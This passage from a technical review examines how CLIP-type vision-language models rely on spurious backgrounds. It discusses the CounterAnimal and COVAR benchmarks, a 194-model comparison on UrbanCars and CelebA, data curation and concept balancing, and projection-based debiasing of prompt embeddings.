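| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

On CounterAnimal-I, the ImageNet models had larger drops than the CLIP models with all four architectures. The comparison between models with similar scores on the easy set also reversed. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 85.1% on the easy set and 66.6% on the hard set. A high-resolution version of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 84.1% on the easy set and 71.6% on the hard set, 5 points higher than the ImageNet model.

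Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that web data and ImageNet contain different spurious features. The selected backgrounds do sometimes differ. For the brambling, a small finch, the CLIP model's hard background was sky and the ImageNet model's was water. But the control also means that CounterAnimal can't show that ImageNet models are more robust in general, because each kind of model did better on photographs selected by the other kind's errors. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that changing the standard test set could reverse which models looked more robust. CounterAnimal does show that CLIP models have weaknesses that tests built around ImageNet models, such as ImageNet-A, can miss.

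### How much of the gap comes from the background?

Removing the background narrowed the gap between the easy and hard sets but did not close it, which suggests that the background is not the only cause. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in a picture, to paint everything outside the animal grey. They then cropped the picture around the animal and enlarged the crop. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, this reduced the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

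Rubinstein and colleagues also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input alongside the picture. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy set and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard set, so the gap only narrowed from 17.0 to 15.2 points. Grey backgrounds hardly changed the gaps for two models trained on curated data, which stayed at about 10 and 6 points. They concluded that the hard photographs may be about 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than a spurious background.

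The AlphaCLIP result is the weaker evidence because the model still receives the background, and Rubinstein and colleagues found on Waterbirds that the background still has some influence. In the grey-background test, the segmentation model outlines several objects in each picture, and the researchers chose the outline for which CLIP gave the true class the highest probability. This is a problem because nobody could do it in practice without already knowing the true class. The choice had little effect on the result, however, because a method that chose the outline without the label left a gap of 8.8 points.

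Cropping enlarges the animal as well as removing its surroundings, so part of the 6.5-point improvement may come from size. But the segmentation model may outline animals less accurately when they blend into a hard background, in which case the background would still cause some of the remaining 8.5-point gap. The split between 6.5 and 8.5 points is therefore only a rough estimate.

Some of the extra difficulty probably comes from the animals themselves. A vulture photographed against the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded. *Concept Regions Matter* points out a similar pose difference between the easy and hard flamingos. Even the best ImageNet models lost about 8 points on CounterAnimal. That fits a general difference in difficulty, although those models may also rely on the backgrounds.

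### Which part of the image led to the error?

*Concept Regions Matter* took a different approach, tracing each wrong answer to a part of the image. Its cluster-importance method first groups image patches with similar embeddings, so that one cluster might cover a swan and another the water. It then blocks the encoder's attention to one cluster at a time and measures how far the image's similarity to the text prompt falls:

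$$\Delta s_k=\cos(z,t)-\cos(z_k,t),\qquad w_k=\frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the full image, $z_k$ is its embedding with cluster $k$ blocked, and $t$ is the embedding of the prompt for the predicted class. The weight $w_k$ is the cluster's share of the total fall. The researchers compared a map of these weights with an outline of the foreground and called an error background-driven if the map matched the background better than the foreground. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

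CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% of those on the hard set were background-driven. In about 60% of all errors, the model confused similar classes, such as labelling a jaguar as a cheetah. Background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets.

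This is much less than the 6.5 points that Rubinstein and colleagues removed with grey backgrounds. The difference may be because the cluster-importance method counts errors in which the background suggests a wrong class but misses those in which a helpful background is absent. Suppose that snow and the animal's shape both make a picture more similar to the "polar bear" prompt. On grass, without the snow's help, the model may choose "brown bear" because of the animal's shape. The method would attribute this error to the animal, even though the model would have been right on snow.

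When the usual background is missing, a model may often rank a similar animal just above the right one. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranked the right name among its top five for 96.1% of the easy photographs and 93.2% of the hard ones, a gap of only 2.9 points.

### COVAR: new backgrounds for the same object

The easy and hard sets of CounterAnimal contain different individual animals, so they can differ in pose or coat as well as in background. *Concept Regions Matter* avoids this with COVAR, a benchmark from late 2025 that puts the same object on many backgrounds. The researchers took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles and furniture. They used Emu2, an AI image editor, to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. This gave 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions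 of each image, for example by shrinking or rotating the object, for a total of 396,000.

CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the original pictures. The drop ranged from little or nothing for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes to more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Backgrounds also led to particular wrong answers. For example, the model often labelled pictures with railway tracks "locomotive" or "bullet train", whatever the object was.

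The 23.8-point drop may overstate the effect because Emu2 had not edited the original pictures, so the drop includes any damage it did to the objects in the edited ones. Some classes had almost no loss, which suggests that editing did not always do much harm, but it may have damaged slugs more than warplanes. A better baseline would be pictures that Emu2 had edited to have another typical background.

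*Concept Regions Matter* compared 18 CLIP-type models on COVAR, including SigLIP 2 models from 2025. The table shows eight of them:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Same share, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5% | 17.1% | 30.1% |
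| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 62.2% | 15.7% | 30.2% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | WebLI | 64.9% | 20.3% | 39.3% |
| ViT-H/14, 378 pixels | DFN-5B (curated) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 30.4% |

Even the most accurate model got about a third of the images wrong. Background-driven errors make up a larger share of the errors of the newer SigLIP 2 models than of most other models, but this share can rise because a model makes fewer errors of other kinds. The SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 makes background-driven errors on about 7% of all images, the same as OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 makes them on about 16%, so it does seem to rely more on backgrounds.

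These figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that curated training data reduces reliance on the background. Among the ViT-L/14 models, the background-driven share was 15.7% with DataComp and 16.9% with LAION-2B. Among the ViT-B/32 models, the share was higher with DataComp than with OpenAI's data.

The size of the object had a clearer effect. When the researchers shrank the object within a larger scene, the DataComp ViT-L/14's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 32.6%, and the background-driven share of its errors nearly doubled. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy to 30.3%, but the background-driven share rose only from 15.7% to 17.1%. A new viewpoint seems to make the object itself harder to recognise, whereas a smaller object gives the background more influence. This agrees with Abbasi and colleagues' finding that large objects dominate CLIP's embeddings. Wang and colleagues had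 removed photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the picture, so CounterAnimal probably underestimates how much the background affects recognition of distant animals.

### Ambiguous names and writing in images

CounterAnimal and COVAR both begin with the background. *From What to How* instead searched CLIP for unexpected reasons behind its predictions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an image's internal representation as a combination of a few components. It had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active for any image, and many matched a recognisable concept. They estimated the contribution of component $j$ to the similarity $y$ between an image and a prompt as

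$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where $a_j$ is the component's activation. This approximates how much the similarity would fall if the component were switched off.

The researchers measured how much each component usually contributes for images that show a class. They then looked at images of other things that CLIP matched strongly with the class name, and flagged components whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above usual. They inspected these by hand and listed 76 failures caused by ambiguous words, 78 by compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 by writing in the image and 57 by spurious features. The first two categories, which involve the class name, made up about two thirds of the failures.

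Class names may also affect the results on CounterAnimal. The model used for selection recognised 68.9% of water snakes in water but only 1.2% of those on the ground. Yet Wang and colleagues found similar numbers of the two in LAION-5B, 34 in water and 29 on the ground. The word "water" in the prompt may have led the model to match it with pictures of water. An ImageNet classifier avoids this problem because it doesn't take class names as input. The same effect could contribute to the drop in accuracy on water ouzels, from 81.2% in water to 48.1% on the ground. Replacing "water ouzel" in the prompt with the bird's other name, "dipper", would be a simple test.

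*From What to How* also measured how well CLIP separates real images of a class from misleading ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding detail and sentence templates to the prompts raised the score by about 0.15 for ambiguous words and 0.12 for writing in images. It did not improve the score for spurious features, where the change was −0.005 with a standard error of 0.012.

These tests may exaggerate the advantage of text prompts over linear classifiers on spurious features, because the test images included 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet, which classifiers trained on ImageNet are especially likely to have learned. CounterAnimal has the opposite selection problem.

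A medical example in *From What to How* is more direct evidence that such classifiers can learn a spurious feature. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, on the embeddings of a CLIP-type model for skin images. Making the images redder lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other images from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as a sign that the image did not show melanoma. When the researchers randomly varied the redness of the embeddings during training, the drop in accuracy on melanomas was only 5.1 points. They did not run the same test with text prompts, so this example does not show that zero-shot classification would have been safer.

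CounterAnimal can also test classifiers trained on embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas train such classifiers to tell apart two similar animals, each shown on only one background, and then test them with the backgrounds swapped. One pair is the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken. If all the ptarmigans in training are on snow, a classifier could fail the test because it learned to recognize the bird's white winter feathers instead of the snow.

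## 194 models compared: model size, data and curation

CounterAnimal and COVAR each covered about 20 CLIP-type models, too few to separate the effects of model size, training data and image resolution. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published a comparison of 194 public models, all used zero-shot. The models range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They include SigLIP 2 and others from 2025, but many are older.

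### CelebA and UrbanCars

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blonde hair from other hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Blonde men are the rarest of the four groups, and models are usually least accurate on them. The prompts describe hair colours, as in "a photo of a person with golden hair".

UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a secondary object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, made each image by pasting a car onto the middle of a scene, such as an alley or a forest road, and a smaller object, such as a stop sign or a cow, to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickups. Cars, backgrounds and objects each come in two kinds, which makes eight groups. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, so both are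 misleading in only 0.25% of images. The test set is balanced. As with Waterbirds, a zero-shot model that relies on the background or the object must have learned to do so from web data.

Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars can also be low because the prompts don't fit many of the cars. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country" in their prompts because these could match the background. They described urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup". But the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 68 country car models, including more than 40 vans, minivans or SUVs from makers other than Jeep and an Aston Martin convertible. A vision-language model could match a minivan with "compact" rather than "pickup" without using the background.

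The groups are also small. Nearly all the published UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which implies about 125 images per group, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4 points. Random guessing between the two classes would give about 50% in every group. Li and colleagues advised against using worst-group accuracy for this dataset because it reflects mainly the groups in which both features are misleading. They preferred to report how much accuracy falls when the background, the object or both are unusual.

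### Larger models

Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size, by data and by accuracy, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

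Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, but model size barely predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Switching to the 80 prompt templates normally used for ImageNet raised the correlation with UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19 for model size and from 0.41 to 0.49 for data size.

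Correlations across all 194 models mix the effect of size with other differences, since developers often give their largest models the best data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that shared a family, training dataset, resolution and patch size but differed in the size of the vision transformer. These sets gave 26 pairs:

| | Average change with the larger model | Pairs that improved | Pairs that got worse |
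|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | −0.6 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | −4.2 points | 12 | 13 |

The average loss on UrbanCars comes entirely from Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, which make up nine of the 26 pairs. In those nine pairs, the larger model scored 14.9 points lower on average. In one case, accuracy fell from 82.4% for the base size to 34.4% for the next size up. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model scored 1.5 points higher on average, with ten gains and six losses. This evidence is too weak to say that size generally makes CLIP-type models less robust, but it does show that a larger model can be much worse, at least with these prompts.

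Even within one family, scores don't rise steadily with size. Four CLIP models trained on LAION-2B scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, in order of size. Some pairs also differ in more than size. According to LAION's *Large scale OpenCLIP*, its g/14 model saw fewer training samples than its smaller H/14 model. The only pair in which the larger model did worse on ImageNet compares a g/14 with an H/14.

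Sarridis and colleagues also calculated the correlations separately for each kind of conflict in UrbanCars:

| Misleading feature | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with data size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Nearby object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

They conclude that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context matches the car but becomes unreliable when several features conflict with it. The table suggests a narrower explanation, since a misleading background hardly weakened the correlation with model size, while a misleading object halved it. Larger models may be better at recognising a small cow beside the car, and the cow then makes the image more similar to the "pickup" prompt. Qu and Xie's results also fit this explanation, because their largest CLIP model was almost as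 sensitive to unusual pairs of objects as their smallest.

Patch size mattered more consistently. In seven matched pairs, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points, and only one pair improved. The same change raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 1.6 points. Higher resolution raised accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 3.4 points and barely changed it on CelebA. The car fills at most a quarter of an UrbanCars image, so smaller patches may preserve details that larger ones lose, while the face in a CelebA portrait is large enough for either patch size.

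### The same models on CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about size in 2024. Among the 21 CLIP models they tested on CounterAnimal, larger ones lost less accuracy on the hard photographs, while more training data alone did not reliably help. But their conclusion about size came from models trained on LAION-2B and on OpenAI's data, and they tested no SigLIP models. Both studies include the LAION-2B series:

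| LAION-2B model | CounterAnimal, hard set | CounterAnimal, drop | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 78.4% |

The largest model performs best on both tests, and only the H/14 departs sharply from the trend on UrbanCars. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the groups tested different models.

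The choice of datasets matters too. Wang and colleagues excluded LAION-400M and the ViT-B/32 from their analysis of scale because they had used that combination to select the photographs. The smallest remaining dataset was OpenAI's, with 400 million pairs. A ViT-B/16 trained on it lost 16.5 points on CounterAnimal, against 20.0 for one trained on LAION-2B, which is five times larger. On UrbanCars, the LAION-2B model did better, with 67.2% against 51.2%. But OpenAI and LAION collected their data differently, so size may not explain either result. LAION-400M and LAION-2B are more alike, and with a ViT-B/16 their results differ by less than a point on both tests. With the coarser ViT-B/32, however, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 52.0% for LAION-400M and 66.0% for LAION-2B.

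The correlation of 0.41 with data size also covers a much wider range, including tiny datasets. CommonPool, which Sarridis and colleagues list as unfiltered, comes in four sizes. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2% for models trained on 13 million pairs, 40.7% for 128 million, 62.0% for one billion and 60.8% for 12.8 billion. More data improved worst-group accuracy up to about a billion pairs but not beyond that, although ImageNet accuracy rose from 54.0% to 74.7% over the last step. The models trained on 13 million pairs scored only 3.8% on ImageNet, so they could barely recognise anything.

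Other differences probably come from the tests. On CounterAnimal, models choose from 1,000 names, so a larger model that is better at telling similar animals apart will get more photographs right on any background. UrbanCars has only two classes, so this skill helps less, and a slight influence from the context can reverse the answer. The UrbanCars score is also the lowest of eight group scores, so one weak group can determine it, while Wang and colleagues average over 45 animals.

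The images also differ. CounterAnimal uses real photographs in which the animal fills most of the frame, whereas UrbanCars uses composites of a fairly small car with a second object beside it, and few web photographs look like that. A large model may respond to this unusual composition in ways that would not matter in ordinary pictures, and CounterAnimal cannot test this because it has no second object. UrbanCars has the advantage of showing the same kinds of car on every background, so differences like an animal's pose or winter coat cannot explain its result.

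### How much of the 25-point gap comes from curation?

Models trained on curated data did better in both studies. On CounterAnimal, the accuracy of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B fell 16.0 points from the easy set to the hard set, compared with 9.4 for DataComp-1B and 10.2 for DFN-2B. DataComp-1B is half the size of LAION-2B, so quantity cannot explain its advantage. The curated models were also more accurate on the easy set, but Wang and colleagues found that they still did better on effective robustness, which accounts for that difference.

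Sarridis and colleagues report a larger effect on UrbanCars. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.7% for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, and 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. They attribute the gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but the published figures do not support that.

CommonCrawl-2.5B was probably curated. CommonCrawl is a public archive of web pages, and Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying CLIP Data*, used a method called MetaCLIP to select 2.5 billion image-text pairs from it. The Hugging Face model card *MetaCLIP model, huge-sized version, patch resolution 14* describes one of the resulting models, whose file name contains "fullcc2.5b". The three largest CommonCrawl-2.5B models in the survey have the same sizes as Xu and colleagues' models and ImageNet scores within 1.3 points of theirs. Raw data would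 have given worse results, since a ViT-B/32 that Xu and colleagues trained on unselected English pairs reached 57.4% on ImageNet, while the survey's ViT-B/32 reached 66.2%.

DFNDR-2B was also built with dataset reinforcement, which adds information from other models, such as generated captions, to the original pairs. DFN-2B used the same kind of learned filter without reinforcement, and its models averaged 62.8%, about the same as LAION-2B's 62.2%. So about 16 points of the 25-point gap are between two datasets that both used a learned filter. Many of the DFNDR-2B models also belong to one recent family, MobileCLIP2, whose architecture may have contributed to their scores. On CelebA the gap almost disappears, with 78.0% for DFNDR-2B and 77.7% for CommonCrawl-2.5B.

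Comparing models that differ only in their data is a better test. Sarridis and colleagues found seven groups of models with the same family, resolution and patch size but different training datasets. They conclude that curated and larger datasets tend to do better, but they present the result only as a chart. Their tables allow some of the comparisons. These are worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars for CLIP models:

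| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-400M | 29.6% | 51.2% | – | – | – |
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% | – | – | – |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% | – | – | – |
| DataComp-1B | 70.4% | 61.2% | – | – | – |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% | 72.8% | 48.8% | 78.4% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 55.6% |
| DFN-5B | – | – | – | 84.8% | – |

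CommonCrawl-2.5B is among the best datasets with the two smaller architectures but is 22 to 25 points behind LAION-2B with the three larger ones. Its low average therefore comes from the large models, and a dataset's effect depends heavily on the architecture. The DataComp-1B figures need particular caution. Its ViT-B/32 beat its ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, which happened with no other dataset in the table, so those two models probably differ in more than patch size.

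The strongest evidence for curation is a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, which scored 36 points above the LAION-2B version. But the LAION-2B version was unusually weak for its family, and DFN-5B has more than twice as many image-text pairs. Models trained on DataComp-1B and on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%. Curation probably helps in some cases, but these comparisons don't show how much.

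### What filters and balancing change

The most common curation procedure is similarity filtering, in which developers embed each image and its caption with an existing CLIP model and discard the pairs with low similarity. LAION and DataComp both used OpenAI's CLIP for this. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that LAION imitates OpenAI's unreleased dataset but still depends on OpenAI's model as a filter. DFN-2B and DFN-5B use a data filtering network, which is trained specifically to recognise good pairs.

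Filters of both kinds remove captions that have little to do with the picture, such as file names. This should help a model learn the core feature, because the word "cow" then appears more reliably with a cow, but it may not weaken the link between cows and grass. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 photographs of cows on grass and 500 of cows on beaches, all with the caption "a cow". A filter that relies partly on grass might keep 60% of the grass photographs and 40% of the beach ones, which would raise the ratio of grass to beach from 20 to 1 to 30 to 1. Captions that mentioned the beach might prevent this because they would match the beach photographs better. Neither Sarridis and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured how filtering changed such ratios.

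Research on social bias shows that a data filter can improve accuracy and also strengthen an unwanted association. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models, measuring how much more closely one social group's embeddings matched pleasant images or words than another group's did. The choice of training dataset predicted these associations best, and architecture had little effect. Datasets filtered to improve accuracy tended to produce stronger associations, especially when a neural network did the filtering. *Data Matters Most* (2025) also finds that the source of the data is the key factor in social bias and that larger models or datasets are not automatically fairer. These associations are not classification errors, so the results do not contradict the gains on CounterAnimal.

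MetaCLIP instead balances the data by concept, without using a model to judge the pairs. Xu and colleagues designed it to reproduce OpenAI's method from the brief description in the CLIP paper. They compiled a list of 500,000 words and phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet (an English dictionary database) and searched the captions for them. About 16,000 entries accounted for 94.5% of matches, while 114,000 had none.

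They then limited each entry to about $t$ = 20,000 pairs. If $n_e$ captions contain entry $e$, the entry selects each of those captions with probability $t/n_e$, or with certainty if $n_e$ is below $t$. The dataset keeps a pair if at least one of its entries selects it, so the probability is

$$P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_{e}\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{n_e}\right)\right)$$

where the product covers every entry found in the caption. The word "photo" appeared in 54 million captions, so it selects only about one in 2,700 of them. With 400 million pairs in each case, a ViT-B/32 reached 57.4% on ImageNet when trained on raw English data, 60.8% on pairs that matched the list and 65.5% after balancing.

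Balancing changes how often a concept appears but has little effect on which other concepts appear with it. Suppose "cow" occurs in 200,000 captions and "grass" in two million. A caption that mentions only the cow has a 10% chance of selection, and one that mentions both has a 10.9% chance, so the proportion of cow captions that mention grass rises slightly. A caption that mentions a word with fewer than 20,000 matches, such as "glacier", is always kept. Balancing can thus preserve cows in places that are rare on the web, but "beach" is probably too common to benefit much. Grass that appears in an image but not in its caption has no effect on selection.

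*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) describes a simplified version in which each caption has only one keyword. Balancing then adjusts the frequencies of the keywords. If $p(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of images $x$ for keyword $y$ and $q(y)$ is the keyword's new frequency, the new dataset has the distribution

$$p'(x,y)=p(x\mid y)\,q(y)$$

The images for "cow" are a random sample of the original images, so about the same proportion show grass. To change that proportion, developers would have to balance combinations of objects and backgrounds, which requires knowing what each image shows. None of these methods directly controls the animal's size in the picture either.

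On UrbanCars, MetaCLIP-400M did slightly better than LAION-400M with both architectures in the table, by 2.4 and 4.8 points. With groups this small, those differences could be due to chance. MetaCLIP-400M beat OpenAI's dataset by 20 points or more, even though both use concept balancing. This larger gap probably comes from the web pages or from details that OpenAI did not publish.

### Rare concepts and frequent pairs

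Balancing is better suited to concepts that are rare on the web. Udandarao and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the concepts they studied occurred at almost negligible frequencies. Concept frequencies were correlated across four datasets that differed in size and curation method, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. Ordinary curation evidently left the pattern of common and rare concepts largely intact.

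Udandarao and colleagues then collected 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On these images, 40 CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for the most capable models. They cite Parashar and colleagues (2024), who found supporting results for rare concepts in LAION-2B using captions alone. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) also studies class imbalance, in datasets ranging from 12 million image-text pairs to MetaCLIP's 2.5 billion.

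Almost any clear picture of a wormsnake would help with rarity, but more pictures in the same setting would not remove a spurious correlation. Both problems can occur together, because a rare animal may also appear in only one setting. Ten photographs of a wormsnake, all on leaves, give a model little basis for separating the snake from the leaves. With 10,000 such photographs, the model would probably recognise the snake more easily, but the correlation would remain.

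Li and colleagues found that many photographs of cardboard cartons in LAION, a dataset of web images, carry a watermark, often the kind that sellers print across product pictures. Adding a translucent watermark to ImageNet's test images made zero-shot CLIP models 12 to 16 points more accurate on the carton class. That is only six to eight more correct answers, because ImageNet has 50 test images per class. The gain was at least as large for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B as for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M. Collecting more carton photographs from the same sellers would add more watermarks, so the data would need cartons without watermarks or other products with them.

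## Correcting the prompts and embeddings without retraining

Someone who downloads a trained model can still change the text prompts or adjust the embeddings before comparing them, even though it is too late to improve the training data. These corrections leave both encoders unchanged, and most researchers test them by measuring worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

### What the embedding of a class name contains

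A background encoded in a prompt's embedding can affect every zero-shot prediction. In *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, Dai and Joshi (2024) looked for such backgrounds in CLIP. They collected 800 to 1,000 images for each of four animal categories and four place categories, and measured the cosine similarity between prompts and images that did not contain the thing named in the prompt.

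"A photo of a cow" matched images of pastures without cows better than images of deserts, and "a photo of a camel" matched images of deserts without camels better than images of pastures. Pandas and bamboo forests showed the same pattern, as did polar bears and glaciers. It also held in reverse, with prompts that named a place and images that showed only an animal. For "a photo of a dog", forests and deserts differed much less, which makes sense because dogs have no typical landscape. Some of the similarity may reflect that "cow" and "pasture" are related in meaning, but the effect on classification is the same, because the model still scores an empty pasture as somewhat similar to a cow.

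The structure of the embeddings also makes a repair plausible. If an embedding is roughly an object plus a background, subtracting the background should leave the object. Zaazou and Thomas compared the embedding of a prompt with two nouns, such as "a photo of a bird, swamp", with the sum of the embeddings for the bird and the swamp alone. Across 5,000 pairs of words, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 for a CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.93 for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. With CLIP, it would be only about 0.68 if the two-noun prompt were no closer to the single-noun prompts than they are to each other. The image encoders add up objects and backgrounds in a similar way, though less exactly.

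### Projecting out a direction

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, do this subtraction with a projection. For Waterbirds they wrote eight descriptions of backgrounds, such as "This is a picture of a forest." The embeddings of these descriptions form the columns of a matrix $A$, and the projection is

$$P_0=I-A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

Multiplying a prompt's embedding by $P_0$ removes the part that is a linear combination of the eight descriptions' embeddings. With a single description, whose embedding is $a$, the prompt's embedding $z$ becomes $z-\frac{a\cdot z}{a\cdot a}\,a$.

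Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first describes the bird and is positive for waterbirds, and the second describes the background and is positive for water. Let the "waterbird" prompt be $(1,\,0.5)$ and the "landbird" prompt $(-1,\,-0.5)$, so that each prompt includes some of the usual background. A waterbird in a forest might have the embedding $(0.4,\,-1)$. Its inner product is $0.4-0.5=-0.1$ with the "waterbird" prompt and $+0.1$ with the "landbird" prompt, so the model wrongly labels it a landbird. Projecting out the background direction $(0,\,1)$ changes the prompts to $(1,\,0)$ and $(-1,\,0)$. The inner products are then $0.4$ and $-0.4$, so the model correctly labels it a waterbird.

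The example assumes that the background prompt's embedding contains nothing about birds. Dai and Joshi's results make this doubtful, since prompts for places also matched pictures of the animals that live there. Suppose the embedding of "a photo of water" is $(0.6,\,0.8)$, which partly encodes waterbirds. Projecting it out changes the "waterbird" prompt to $(0.4,\,-0.3)$, which removes part of the core feature and makes the prompt favour land backgrounds instead of water. The bird in the forest is still classified correctly, but the same bird on water, $(0.4,\,1)$, scores $0.16-0.3=-0.14$ and is misclassified as a landbird.

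Chuang and colleagues therefore added a second step, called calibration. They wrote pairs of sentences that describe the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, such as a landbird in a forest and a landbird in the ocean. Subtracting one embedding from the other should cancel most of what concerns the bird. With $\delta_k$ for the difference between the two embeddings in pair $k$, and $n$ for the number of pairs, the calibrated projection is

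$$P_{\text{cal}}=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k\,\delta_k^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the paired sentences differ, and a larger $\lambda$ shrinks it more. Calculating $P_{\text{cal}}$ needs no images and no training. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Model | Untouched | Projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
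| Waterbirds | CLIP ResNet-50 | 39.6% | 48.1% | 74.0% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 45.3% | 61.4% | 68.8% |
| CelebA | CLIP ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 71.1% | 76.1% |

Plain projection made both models worse on CelebA, where the descriptions covered men and women. The two entries of 61.4% have identical average accuracies, so one may be a copying error. Calibration helped in all four cases. When the sentence pairs left out the class and described only the spurious feature, the ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. The direction that represents "male" or "forest" therefore seems to depend on what else the sentence mentions. Even the calibrated ViT-L/14 remained well below the 86.9% that Chuang and colleagues list for a small network trained on labelled birds.

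### Describing the background in words or pictures

Dai and Joshi tried a plain projection on the image embeddings instead of the prompts. For each Waterbirds image, they removed the direction of a text describing its background, which they took from the dataset's labels. Whether this helped depended on the wording. The worst-group accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer was 35.7% without the projection, fell to 17.5% with "a photo of land" or "a photo of waterbody", and rose to 46.6% with the more specific "ocean", "lake", "forest" and "bamboo forest".

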